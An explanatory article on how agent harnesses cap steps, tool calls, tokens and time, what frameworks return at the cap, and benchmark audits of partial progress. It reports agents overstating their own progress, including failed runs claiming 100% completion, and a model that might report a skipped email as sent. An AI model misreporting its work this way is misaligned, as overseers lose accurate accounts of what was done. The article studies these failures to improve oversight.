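# Capping an AI agent's tool calls and handing partial results to a human

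## How an agent run is limited and what can be handed back

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model use tools, which are functions outside the model that search the web, open a file, click a button or run a command. A person gives the agent a task, and the agent works alone, making anywhere from a handful of tool calls to hundreds. Most software for running agents lets its operator set a maximum number of tool calls. The agent stops when it reaches the maximum, even if the task is unfinished, and someone receives whatever it has produced.

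### The agent loop

A model takes in text and produces text, which can include tool calls, requests in a fixed format to do things like run a command or fetch a page. The model cannot execute these requests itself, so a separate program around it, the harness, carries them out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's task, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call. The harness executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call or the run reaches a limit.

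Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation of a model fixing the failing tests for one file. On the first pass, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second, it reads the file and the tests. On the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it writes a sentence to the user saying the bug is fixed.

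That makes five tool calls in four steps. A tool call is one request by the model to an outside function. A step is one pass of the loop, in which the model responds and the harness carries out its tool calls. A run is the whole attempt, from the instruction to the stop. Many sources say "turn" instead of "step", but others use "turn" for a whole exchange with the user, so a limit of "50 turns" could mean 50 steps or 50 exchanges. Anthropic's turn in this example is a single step, as is the turn in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), a study of coding agents. Bolin's turn lasts from the user's message to the agent's reply and can include hundreds of tool calls.

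A cap is a limit on steps or tool calls that the harness enforces whatever the model does, and a capped run is one that ended because it reached its cap. A partial result is the work, evidence and changed state present when a run stops before the task is complete. If the agent in Anthropic's example has a cap of two steps, it stops before the edit, and the partial result is a test log and the text of two files. With a cap of three steps, the file is already correct and the tests pass, but the run ends in an error with no closing message, so the person who gets the error has to inspect the file to find out that nothing remains to be fixed. This is why a handoff, the transfer of an unfinished task to a person or another agent, has to include an account of the task's state, which the model or the harness must produce.

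### Why long runs become expensive

The model remembers nothing between requests, as Anthropic explains in its guide to prompt caching, so the harness sends the full history again at every step. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, write the length of that history after *t* tool calls as

Kₜ ≈ |q| + Σ (|rᵢ| + |aᵢ| + |oᵢ|), summed from i = 1 to t,

where q is the task, rᵢ the model's reasoning, aᵢ the tool call and oᵢ the tool's output. The bars count tokens, the word fragments in which models read text and providers charge for it. Most of the sum is tool output. In the web-search agents that Liu and colleagues measured, it made up 96.7% of the history by the fourth step.

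Now let every step add the same number of tokens, *k*, and ignore the short task description. Step 1 processes k tokens, step 2 processes 2k, and n steps together process

k · (1 + 2 + … + n) = k · n(n + 1)/2.

With k = 2,000, a run of 50 steps processes 2.55 million tokens and a run of 200 steps processes 40.2 million. The longer run has four times as many steps but processes nearly sixteen times as many tokens, although its final history is only four times as long (400,000 tokens against 100,000). Real steps vary in size, but total tokens still grow quadratically in any harness that resends everything. This growth matters for the bill because agents read far more than they write. *The Harness Effect* (2026), a paper on the costs of business agents, cites ratios near 100 input tokens for each output token.

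Prompt caching reduces this cost a good deal. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, at $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million tokens written to a five-minute cache and $0.20 per million read from it. At those prices, excluding the model's output, the 50-step run costs $10.20 without caching and $0.99 with it, and the 200-step run costs $160.80 without caching and $9.96 with it. Caching cuts both bills by more than nine tenths, but the longer run still costs about ten times as much because the provider charges for every cached token at every step.

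Caching does not shorten the history. Bolin writes that cache hits make the computation needed to sample the model linear rather than quadratic. According to *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on the token costs of coding agents, caching leaves the number of processed tokens unchanged. Cached text also takes up room in the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one request. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for some older ones. At 2,000 tokens a step, the larger window fills at about step 500 and the smaller one at about step 100. Problems can start earlier because accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic and others call context rot.

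Extra steps do not reliably improve an agent's results. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with tests, and ranked the four runs of each task by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

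Bai and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and give up. That is plausible, but the failed tasks were presumably also harder, and a harder task would take any agent longer, even one that was making progress. The comparison also does not show what a particular expensive run would have achieved with another twenty steps.

### Limits that fire at different moments

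Pydantic, which makes a Python library for building agents, argues for limits because a loop that never meets its end condition keeps calling the model until something outside stops it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes software for testing models. Its *Setting Limits* recommends limits because an agent can get stuck with no realistic prospect of finishing, and because a command can hang indefinitely.

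The operator can limit a run by steps, tool calls, tokens, money or time, and the choice affects how many steps the agent can take. For example, suppose an agent that compares suppliers makes three web lookups a step, takes 20 seconds over each step and pays the cached prices above. Each step adds 2,000 tokens on a run where the pages are short, and 20,000 on a run where the agent opens long documents. The table shows the step at which each run would reach each limit if that limit were the only one.

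| Limit | Short pages | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| 90 tool calls | step 30 | step 30 |
| $0.60 | step 36 | step 6 |
| 1.5 million processed tokens | step 39 | step 12 |
| 15 minutes | step 45 | step 45 |
| 50 steps | step 50 | step 50 |

With all five limits in force, the limit on tool calls ends the first run, and the limit on money ends the second after a fifth of the steps. A cap on steps controls spending only loosely, because the same 50 steps process 2.55 million tokens in one column and 25.5 million in the other. If a command hangs on step 2, only the time limit can end the run, because the other four counts stop rising.

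The limits also differ in whether a harness can enforce them before they are exceeded. A harness can count steps and tool calls before it allows the next one. Pydantic's library, for instance, checks its step limit at the start of each step but by default checks its token limits after each response, because the provider reports usage with the response. A single response can also exceed a spending limit, so Anthropic advises developers to leave headroom for it. Overspending by a few cents rarely matters, but a tool call might send an email or delete a record, so it matters more that the harness can refuse a call before executing it.

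UK AISI separates an agent's clock time from its working time, which excludes waiting for a busy server or for a person's approval. Docker, a software company whose tools also run agents, counts only working time against its time limit, since otherwise the limit could expire while the user was away.

Token limits are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a countdown of tokens so it can pace itself and wrap up. Anthropic calls the number a soft hint, and the model may exceed it. This is an advisory budget, meaning a limit that the model is told about and is supposed to plan for, whether or not the harness enforces it. The countdown charges each token only once, so a 50-step run that adds 2,000 tokens a step would use 100,000 tokens of the budget. A limit of 100,000 *processed* tokens would end the same run at step 10, because it counts earlier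 tokens again at every step.

Whatever unit a cap uses, someone has to set it in advance with little information. Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use before starting a task. The predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low. Human judgement of difficulty did not help much either. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Any fixed cap will cut off some runs that needed only a little more, and the operator can't tell beforehand which ones.

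### Four ways to respond to a long run

A long agent run can cause several separate problems. It costs money and fills the context window. It may also fail to converge, meaning that the agent keeps acting without getting closer to the goal. Each additional tool call also risks an action that nobody wanted.

The crudest response to reaching the limit is to stop with an error. This caps the cost, ends a run that is going in circles and prevents further actions, but it does not undo earlier ones, such as file edits or sent messages. The recipient is told only that the limit was reached and must reconstruct the rest. That is fine for some purposes, such as benchmarks, where only a finished task earns credit. UK AISI notes that its software still scores stopped attempts, nearly always as incorrect.

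Stopping with a partial result gives the same protection and also delivers the work done so far. A useful account of that work usually takes at least one more response from the model, so the harness has to reserve part of the limit for it. UK AISI's software lets a developer exempt a piece of code, such as one that writes a summary, from the token limit.

A harness can also pause the run and ask a person. This is the best way to prevent unwanted actions, provided the pause comes before the risky call and not just at a fixed point such as step 50. The person may also notice that the agent is repeating itself and redirect it. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, a guide for engineers, describes systems that save the full state of a run for hours without using computing power. He says most attempts at this fail because the notification gets buried and the saved state is out of date by the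 time somebody answers. Each pause takes a person's attention, and a run that pauses too often is hardly autonomous.

The remaining option is compression, which shortens the history the model sees by deleting, clearing or summarising earlier parts so that the run can continue. Of the four options, only compression makes room in a full context window without ending or interrupting the run. It can also save tokens. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) points out that if the harness holds the history to a fixed size W, n steps process at most n·W tokens, a limit that grows in proportion to the number of steps. A ceiling of 50,000 tokens would cut the 200-step run from 40.2 million tokens to at most 10 million, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries.

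Compression saves less money than the drop in tokens suggests. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* explains that a cache works only while the beginning of the prompt stays identical, so changing an early part of the history makes the provider bill everything after it as new input. Compression can also lose things the agent needs. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive a summary, and Osmani describes goals that lose fidelity as the agent summarises them repeatedly. Compression doesn't help a run that isn't converging. It removes an obstacle that would have ended the run, so the agent continues without making progress, at a lower cost and with more chances to do damage. A harness that compresses therefore still needs some kind of cap.

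Whether a cap is wise depends on how close the run is to completion when it stops. In the 200-step example, a cap at step 150 saves 17.55 million tokens, or 44% of the total. Nothing is lost if the agent was making no progress, but if it would have finished at step 152, the cap saves almost nothing and puts at risk the work that already used 22.65 million tokens. The agent's own assessment is a poor guide because, as Osmani writes, models tend to be too positive when they grade their own work. A better measure is verified progress, the share of a task's checkable subgoals that can be confirmed in the environment, such as a passing test or a form saved in the database.

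The value of a partial result also depends on how much of it the recipient can use. A list of 30 confirmed suppliers out of 40 is useful, and a person can look up the other ten. But a customer database moved three quarters of the way to a new system may be worse than one the agent never touched.

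## What deployed agent software does when the limit is reached

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and limited the length of conversations a little over a week later. Its post on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, said that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into an unsuitable tone. On 17 February, Prakash's *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (2023) reported that the company was considering a limit, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported that it had announced one.

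After five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply, Microsoft's Bing chat prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the conversation, because long sessions could confuse the model. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, but it soon relaxed the cap. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported a cap of six turns per session after five days, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported 20 by the end of March. In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) listed the cap among its measures against harm, as a remedy for "conversational drift".

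Bing could discard the history with little loss because the user already had a reply to each question. A cap on an agent interrupts a task, and it usually has a different purpose. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes an error that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has had since version 0.1. The error prevents infinite loops by ending a program that has used up its maximum number of steps.

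Limits have grown since then. In 2025, LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* showed developers how to raise the default limit, using 100 as its example. The equivalent example in 2026 uses 1,000. These examples are weak evidence of what developers do, but Edge Delta, which sells software that monitors computer systems, has published the limits it uses. Its agents investigate faults by reading logs, metrics and recent code changes. Asan (2026), in *Agents That Run for Hours Without Forgetting, or Going Broke*, writes that the company raised their cap from 10 steps to 500, and from 50 to 1,000 for long-running work.

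If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the history is never compressed, ten steps process 110,000 tokens and 500 steps process about 250 million. A cap of 500 steps therefore does little to control the bill. Edge Delta relies instead on compression, replacing the history with a summary when it fills 65% of the context window.

### What the limits count

*Running agents*, the guide to the JavaScript version of OpenAI's Agents SDK (a library for building agents), gives a default limit of 10 turns. *Runner*, a reference page for the Python version, defines a turn as one call to the model plus any tool calls that result, so a turn is the same as a step. Within that default, an agent can make up to 10 searches if it makes one per step, or up to 50 if it makes five at once.

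LangGraph's limit counts super-steps, a less obvious unit. A LangGraph agent is a graph of nodes, which are functions that call a model or do other work, and a super-step is one round in which the framework runs whichever nodes are due. In the example in LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, a decision node and an action node alternate, so each pass of the agent loop takes two super-steps and a limit of 100 allows about 50 passes. On LangChain's forum, the user nirgi asked in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* whether the limit counts super-steps, visits to nodes or model calls, and whether a developer's own additions to the loop also count.

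Other products count tool calls directly. Cognipeer's *Limits and Token Management*, the documentation of another agent library, describes a setting for the total number of tool executions in a run. *Agent execution limits*, from the workplace-search company Glean, describes a hard cap on tool calls in the agents the company provides to businesses. Glean's reasons for the cap are cost, timeouts, delays for waiting users, and the drift and compounding errors of long chains of calls. The last reason is close to Microsoft's for capping Bing. The page doesn't specify the size of the cap or what the user receives when an agent reaches it, so customers can't tell in advance whether a task will fit. Glean also warns against designs that make one call per database record.

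Time limits are common for unattended runs. Cloudflare limits background runs to 24 hours by default, according to *Agents as tools* in its documentation for building agents on its network.

| Product | Unit | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Steps | 10 by default (JavaScript) | Exception |
| LangChain's LangGraph | Super-steps | A default that the caller can raise | Exception |
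| Edge Delta | Steps | 500, or 1,000 for long-running work | Forced final answer |
| Cognipeer | Tool calls | Set by the developer | Forced final answer |
| Glean, manual runs | Time | Flexible | Warning to the user, or the run continues |
| Glean, scheduled runs | Time | About 30 minutes | Termination without a clear error |
| Cloudflare, background runs | Time | 24 hours by default | Structured status |

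### Raising an exception

In the Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents*, the exception for exceeding the cap is called MaxTurnsExceeded. An exception is a signal that interrupts a program. If the code that started the agent doesn't catch it, that code stops too.

This ending is easy to notice but can leave the recipient with very little. In the OpenAI developer forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports being unable to retrieve the final output or the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have completed some of the work. The developer caught the exception and tried one more round of tool calls, which raised it again. On LangChain's forum, nirgi similarly reports that the caller doesn't get the intermediate state once the error occurs.

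Work done before the limit may still be recoverable. According to Tessl, which publishes documentation for other companies' libraries, exceptions in OpenAI's Python SDK have a field for details of the run, though the field can be empty. In LangGraph, the developer can avoid the exception by adding a counter of remaining steps to the graph's state. The graph checks the counter and finishes before reaching the limit, returning whatever it has.

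OpenAI also lets developers replace the exception with a custom final output. In the documentation's example, this is a fixed sentence that says the agent could not finish and asks the user to narrow the request, without including any of the agent's work. The handler that writes the message has access to the run's data, so a developer could have it list what the tools returned.

### Forcing a final answer

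A harness can also make the model write its own account before the run ends. Suppose an Edge Delta agent has traced a fault to a configuration file. By step 499 it has corrected the file and committed the change to its own copy of the code. It has not pushed the commit to the shared repository or opened a pull request, the formal proposal that a colleague reviews. At step 500, the last one, the ending that Asan describes would go like this:

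1. The harness disables the tools, so the agent cannot begin anything new.
2. The harness sends the model a text-only prompt explaining that its tool calls will no longer run.
3. The same prompt asks for a plain account of what the agent has finished and what is still pending.
4. The model replies in text, and the loop ends.

A good reply would list the correction and the local commit as finished, and the push and the pull request as pending, so that a colleague could complete the job in a few minutes. If the harness left the tools enabled, the agent might well use its last step to push the commit, and nobody would receive a report. Reserving a step for the report uses 0.2% of a 500-step cap but 10% of a ten-step cap, which may be one reason short caps so often end in an error message and no report.

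The model has no tools while it writes this report, so it cannot check anything and has to rely on the history. In a long Edge Delta run, the early part of that history is a summary. Asan calls writing the summary the most dangerous operation in the system. Edge Delta instructs the summarising model to keep exact identifiers, file paths, error messages, decisions and failed approaches, since anything it drops will also be missing from the final report.

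Cognipeer's version starts later, when the model requests a tool call after its allowance has run out. The harness skips the call, adds a message to the history noting the skip, and then adds an instruction to answer directly. The model writes its answer on the next step. Without the note, the history would contain the request but no result, so a model that had asked to send an email could report it as sent.

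The wording of the instruction probably also matters. "Answer directly" works when the agent has already gathered most of the evidence. But a model that has checked 12 of 40 suppliers could give a confident recommendation without mentioning that it hadn't checked the other 28. Edge Delta's instruction to report both finished and pending work makes that omission less likely.

### Pausing for a person

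When an agent pauses at its limit, someone else decides whether it gets more steps. Glean does something close to this for runs that a person starts from its chat page. If one takes too long, Glean warns the user or keeps processing. It terminates scheduled runs that take too long, presumably because nobody is there to answer.

TokenOps, a cost-control system that Microsoft described in August 2026, has a stricter pause. It checks each model call against the run's budget. At about 80% of the budget, it switches the agent to a cheaper model and instructs it to answer from what it has. If the largest possible next call would exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens the permitted output or halts the run. After a halt, it blocks every further call until an operator resumes the run. Its log records the step and the rule that caused the halt, which gives the operator some basis for deciding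 whether to resume.

Microsoft compared TokenOps with having no controls in 27 trials. Average spending fell from $0.068 to $0.014 a run, and the number of runs that finished within budget rose from 18 to 26. Neither figure measures whether the answers were right. Telling an agent to answer early would by itself keep more runs within budget, and Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

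Continuing a run requires saved state as well as permission. OpenAI's SDK can save and resume a run, but OpenAI's guide describes this for human approvals, which it calls expected pauses. The guide classes reaching the turn limit as a failure, along with tool errors. Strands Agents, an open-source library, raises an exception at a different limit, the maximum length of a single response, but it keeps the partial message in the history, and the caller can continue by calling the agent again.

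### Returning a structured status

A structured status is a set of fields that a program can read without interpreting prose. Cloudflare uses one when a parent agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. If the subagent fails, the parent receives a record that marks the run as unsuccessful, gives its status as error, aborted or interrupted, and shows whether a retry could succeed. For an interrupted run, the record also gives a reason, such as "no-progress" or "budget-exceeded", and shows whether the subagent was still working when the parent stopped waiting.

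Cloudflare limits each run to 24 hours. It marks interrupted runs as retryable because the cause is often a software restart. Retrying seems less likely to help a run that used its full 24 hours, since the new attempt would have the same limit. A developer can make the retry rule depend on why the run was interrupted.

Cloudflare also lets a subagent's tools report progress during the run. In the documentation's example, a data-import tool reports that it has loaded 40,000 of 80,000 rows. The software stores the latest report and permanently stores named milestones. If the run then exceeds its budget, the recipient has a figure from the import code and doesn't have to rely on a closing statement by the model. This figure is closer to verified progress, provided the code counts rows the database has accepted.

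Cloudflare's "interrupted" status is provisional. The parent shuts the subagent down when the time runs out, but if the subagent finishes anyway, the parent receives a second notice with the real result. Cloudflare therefore tells developers to write idempotent handlers, which have the same effect whether they run once or twice. A second notice is harder for a person to handle, because they may already have acted on the first. For example, an employee who hears at noon that an import failed and starts entering the records by hand needs to hear quickly if it later succeeds.

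Even a precise status may not show why the agent needed so many steps. Narrative, a data-platform company, returns a named error when an agent exceeds its cap. Its documentation lists two possible causes, a cap that is too low and a model that is looping, and directs developers to the run's messages if the model is looping. Narrative says a cap of three steps is sensible for trivial prompts, but research tasks often need 8 to 15. A research agent that stops at step 3 therefore probably had too low a cap, but the same error at step 15 is much harder to interpret.

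### What can go wrong at the stop

A cap can stop an agent between tool calls that belong together. Suppose an agent is merging two records for the same supplier. If it moves the invoices to the new record first and reaches the cap before deleting the old one, the company is left with a harmless empty duplicate. If it deletes the old record first and reaches the cap before moving the invoices, they are left attached to a record that no longer exists.

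This example is an inference from how caps work, not a reported incident. Edge Delta's unpushed commit is a documented but much milder case. A serious case could occur under the conditions described in Glean's documentation. Administrators can let scheduled agents use write tools without confirmation, and Glean terminates those runs partway through with no clear error.

This risk depends partly on whether the cap counts turns or individual calls. OpenAI's turn includes every tool call in one response, so two writes in the same response belong to the same turn. A cap on individual calls could allow one and skip the other. Dependent writes are safer in a single tool that carries out both or neither.

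Whoever takes over must also avoid repeating writes that succeeded. Edge Delta's harness prevents such repeats after a crash by recording each outside action when it finishes and reusing the saved results after a restart. Otherwise, an agent that started over could open the same pull request twice. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* similarly describes restarting a run without repeating its earlier model calls. A person who takes over after an agent reaches its cap could use the same kind of record to see which actions are already done.

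A partial result can also be mistaken for a complete one. OpenAI's documentation shows the replacement message arriving in the same output field as a finished answer, so a program that emails that field to a customer would presumably send either one. Forced final answers and LangGraph's early return carry the same risk, since both end the run normally. The harness can prevent this mistake by recording whether the result is complete in a separate field, which it can set itself because it enforced the cap.

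Asan documents a related error that can occur long before the cap. Edge Delta's loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, but models sometimes describe a tool call in prose without issuing it in the required format. The loop then ends as if the investigation were complete. To prevent this, Edge Delta's harness prompts the model once to use the proper format, and if that fails, it extracts the call from the prose and executes it. This recovery step presumably has to be disabled during the final report, because the harness could otherwise execute a push that the report only describes as pending.

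Using separate counters for agents that share a budget is a documented bug. Microsoft tested TokenOps on a research agent and a summarising agent that shared a run with a $2 budget. Each agent ran in its own process and kept its own count, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this with a single shared record of spending. By default, each process still reads a local copy and updates the shared total after the call, so agents running at the same time could slightly exceed the budget. A stricter setting reads the shared total before every call, which adds a network round trip.

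Step caps can multiply in the same way. If a main agent capped at ten steps starts three subagents at each step, and each subagent is also capped at ten, the subagents can take 300 steps in total without any counter exceeding ten.

The remaining hazard, which is plausible but conjectural, is that users will press "continue" by habit. If the prompt shows only that the agent has reached its limit, users have no reason to refuse unless they read the history and find one. If they always agree, a 50-step cap only interrupts the agent every 50 steps, and a looping agent gets another 50 steps each time. The prompt could include evidence of the loop. TokenOps already detects when an agent keeps repeating the same action with the same result, and a user who saw that the last 12 searches had returned the same page would have a reason to press "stop".

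## Web agents stopped at 25 actions: how much was done

Most benchmarks credit only finished tasks, so an agent that stops one click short scores the same as one that never finds the right page. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review failed runs action by action to learn how far the agents had got.

WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on test versions of a shop, the shop's administration pages, Reddit, the code-sharing site GitLab and a map. For example, the agent has to find the three best-selling products of January 2023 in one task and subscribe to a trending forum thread in another. At each step the agent takes one browser action, such as a click or a scroll, so a cap of 25 actions is also a cap of 25 steps.

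The reviewers concentrated on the strongest setting, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was limited to 25 actions and had two kinds of help. The harness kept a written memory of facts, progress and obstacles, which the model updated after every action. For most tasks, the agent also received a short guide to the procedure, such as which report to open and which dates to enter, but not the answer. The benchmark's automatic evaluator accepted 51 runs. Reviewers accepted another 12 that had satisfied the request but that the evaluator had rejected, for example because a correct answer was in the wrong format. In total, 63 runs succeeded (38%) and 102 failed.

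### Counting only what the website shows

Verified progress needs a list of things to verify. The annotators divided each task into a small number of subgoals, *m*, that they could check on the website. If zₖ(t) is 1 when subgoal k is confirmed after step t, and 0 otherwise, the progress at step t is

P(t) = (1/m) · Σ zₖ(t), summed from k = 1 to m.

All subgoals counted equally unless the task set explicit weights. Reviewers first checked the state of the website, then the screenshots from before and after each action, whether the action had executed, and the final answer. They used the agent's memory only to find places worth checking. If the memory recorded a saved form but the site showed none, they marked the subgoal unmet. They also marked a subgoal unmet if the evidence was missing or ambiguous.

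P can fall, for instance when an agent overwrites a correct entry, so Gan and colleagues also record the highest value each run reached. Their main result uses this maximum. A person who takes over gets the work as it stands when the run stops, and its P may be lower than the maximum.

The measure counts subgoals, which can take very different amounts of work. For example, an agent completing a shop order might have to enter an address, a phone number, a shipping method and a tracking number. The first three take two actions each. Finding the tracking number in a comment on another order and entering it takes 18, for a total of 24. The agent can start with either the address or the tracking number.

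| Actions taken | Share of the work | P if the easy fields come first | P if the tracking number comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 22 | 92% | 75% | 75% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the agent does the easy fields first, it reaches 75% after a quarter of the work and stays there for the next 17 actions. A recipient who sees "75%" can't tell whether two actions remain or 18. P also doesn't count the search itself, although a person taking over would save time by knowing which orders the agent had already checked.

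### Just over half of the subgoals

Gan and colleagues could analyse 40 failed runs that had used all 25 actions. The runs' maximum verified progress averaged 56.2%. Eight reached at least 80%, and none reached 100%.

At their best point, these runs had typically met a bit more than half of their subgoals. Their partial work had some value, but most were not close to finishing. No run scored 100%, partly because the reviewers had already reclassified runs with demonstrably complete work as successes. The count of eight runs above 80% may understate the number of near misses. With equal weights, a run that misses one of four subgoals scores 75%, so an unfinished run can reach 80% only if its task has at least five subgoals.

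The 56.2% figure has other limitations. It comes from one run per task, and another run could have gone differently. The 40 runs are those that reviewers could analyse, and they may not represent every run that reached the cap. The tasks are also short by current standards, and the agent failed most of them even with a guide. A stronger agent would presumably leave different tasks unfinished.

The agents' own estimates were more generous. Of the 102 failed runs, 18 claimed at least 80% completion and seven claimed 100%.

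The audit's figures on early progress also rest on the agents' unverified estimates, which reviewers could extract in structured form for only 91 of the 165 tasks. The agents reported average gains of 23.6, 19.0, 9.9, 8.6, 7.4 and 4.2 percentage points for the first six actions. These reported gains total 72.7 points, including 42.6 from the first two actions.

Gan and colleagues think early actions bring large gains because they go to navigation and initial information gathering, while later ones more often go to checking, recovery and repeated exploration. They recommend that a monitor treat a plateau after fast early progress as a signal to verify completion or change strategy. That seems sensible as a reason to check on the run, but stopping at every plateau would have ended the run in the example above during a search that was going to succeed.

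### Scrolling, unfinished searches and missing clicks

For each failure, reviewers also looked for the first error that materially reduced the chance of finishing. The most common, in 32 of the 102 failures, was scroll oscillation, in which the agent scrolls up and down without finding anything new or changing its approach. Another 12 repeated an identical action, a search or a path between pages, so 44 runs (43%) went wrong through some kind of repetition.

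In 13 runs the agent ran out of actions before reaching the page or state it needed. These runs are the most obvious candidates for a larger cap. In another 13 it answered before it had the evidence, in nine it went wrong by using invalid action formats, and in eight it left a form or edit incomplete. One agent, asked for a February sales report, entered the dates but stopped without running the report, which a person could do in moments.

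Gan and colleagues give these counts for all 102 failures, including runs that ended before the cap, so the counts don't show how many of the 40 capped runs were looping. The label also records only the first serious error, and an agent that wastes five actions scrolling might still recover.

The 20 tasks that the agent solved only with the guide offer a better clue. Without the guide, seven of those runs used all 25 actions. With it, only one did, and the average fell from 15.0 actions to 8.9. On these tasks the agent mostly lacked directions, and extra actions might not have helped. If a person can see where such a run went wrong, returning it to the agent with a one-line hint may work better than raising the cap. The comparison somewhat overstates the guide's benefit, since it includes only tasks on which the guided run succeeded. On 14 other tasks the agent succeeded only without the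 guide.

The audit also ran the agent with a cap of 15 actions. Guided runs solved 61 tasks with 15 actions and 63 with 25, while unguided runs solved 58 and 57, respectively. Gan and colleagues say that the two budgets are not directly comparable, so these counts are not evidence that the extra ten actions achieved nothing. Longer browsing tasks offer a better test of what a larger cap gains.

### Phone agents with 50 steps

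A cap of 50 steps produced a similar mixture on phones. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) sets 133 tasks in 26 iPhone apps built around one fictional user. Some tasks need only one app, while others need several or require the agent to infer a habit from the user's data. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google failed a total of 422 runs when they could see both the screen and a text description of its elements.

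Jang and colleagues sorted the failures by length and by score, the share of a task's criteria that a judge model considered met. Of these failures, 51% used all 50 steps. Another 26% stopped on their own before the cap with a score below 0.67, which the paper calls giving up, and 23% stopped early with a higher score. On single-app tasks, only 14% of failures reached the cap.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 86% of individual criteria, so these scores are close to verified progress but less strict. Three capped runs by Claude Opus 4.6 or another agent in the study show what the middle of the scale can look like:

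- At 0.45, the agent had found ride receipts and bank transactions for a commuting analysis but had not finished entering them in a spreadsheet.
- At 0.50, it had worked out whose birthday was coming up and bought a gift, but had not booked the dinner.
- At 0.56, it had completed three of four parts of a travel task and still had to send a message.

The phone's owner could finish the second and third fairly quickly. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, and the scores are not an average for capped runs.

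At the other extreme, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 tried to set a 6:45 alarm. It reached the right screen by step 5, then repeated the same swipe 38 times in a row and hit the cap without saving anything. Half of that model's 119 failures contained such loops. For the other five models, Jang and colleagues do not separate looping from continued effort, because their automatic test also flags harmless repeated scrolling.

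In the study, some runs were worth continuing past step 30. On tasks that draw on personal data, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 17% by step 30 to 54% by step 50. There were 46 of these tasks, so a 30-step cap would have cut off about 17 runs that went on to succeed. The success rate on single-app tasks had levelled off by step 20, so the same cap would have prevented almost no successes on those tasks.

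Partial completion is common on longer desktop tasks too. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), four models fully completed 4.6% to 14.0% of 108 tasks and made only partial progress on 50.0% to 67.6%. The median score among all runs that scored above zero, whether or not a cap ended them, was 0.44.

### Three research runs that reached their limits

An agent can also finish its task in a run that reaches the cap. Qiushi Engine is an autonomous research system from Zhejiang University. Its developers tested it on 40 tasks that each require experiments, code and a written report. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* that 37 runs ended normally and three reached their step limit. A judge model checked each result against a list of required research items.

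| Research task | Steps | Items met | Score | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge in dialogue | 40 | 12 of 12 | 1.0 | Nothing on the list |
| Graph-based schema encoding | 60 | 10 of 12 | 0.833 | A dataset and repeated runs |
| Contextual feedback | 75 | 10 of 15 | 0.667 | Response accuracy, repeated runs and three other items |

The first run had completed its research and was still doing its closing checks when it reached the limit. The third had spent much of its time on dependency conflicts, import errors and data formats. Li and colleagues doubt that more steps would have helped it without a change of strategy, though they say nobody can know from the record.

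The three scores average 0.833, slightly above the 0.816 average for all 40 runs. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, three scores from different tasks can't show the effect of a limit, but they do show that reaching the step limit doesn't necessarily mean failure. The lowest score in the set, 0.50, came from a run that ended by itself after 13 steps.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the web audit's. A Qiushi step is a much larger unit than a web action, since an average run makes 223 tool calls in about 28 steps. The scoring is also looser than Gan and colleagues' rule. On the same benchmark, a baseline that invents research results scores about 25%, whereas a reviewer who checks the website would give an invented result no credit.

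### Why the runs at the cap are unusual

Runs that reach a cap disproportionately involve hard tasks or stuck agents, because easy tasks finish early. This selection effect changes with the size of the cap.

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs by one agent, 55 finish by step 12, 30 are long tasks that would finish at step 40, and 15 have been looping since step 5. A cap of 25 stops 45 runs, including the 15 loops, while a cap of 45 stops only the loops. An operator who looked only at the capped runs would think the agent did much worse under the second cap, although it completed 30 more tasks. Because the cap changes which runs are stopped, the 56.2% found at 25 actions can't be applied to an agent with a cap of 500.

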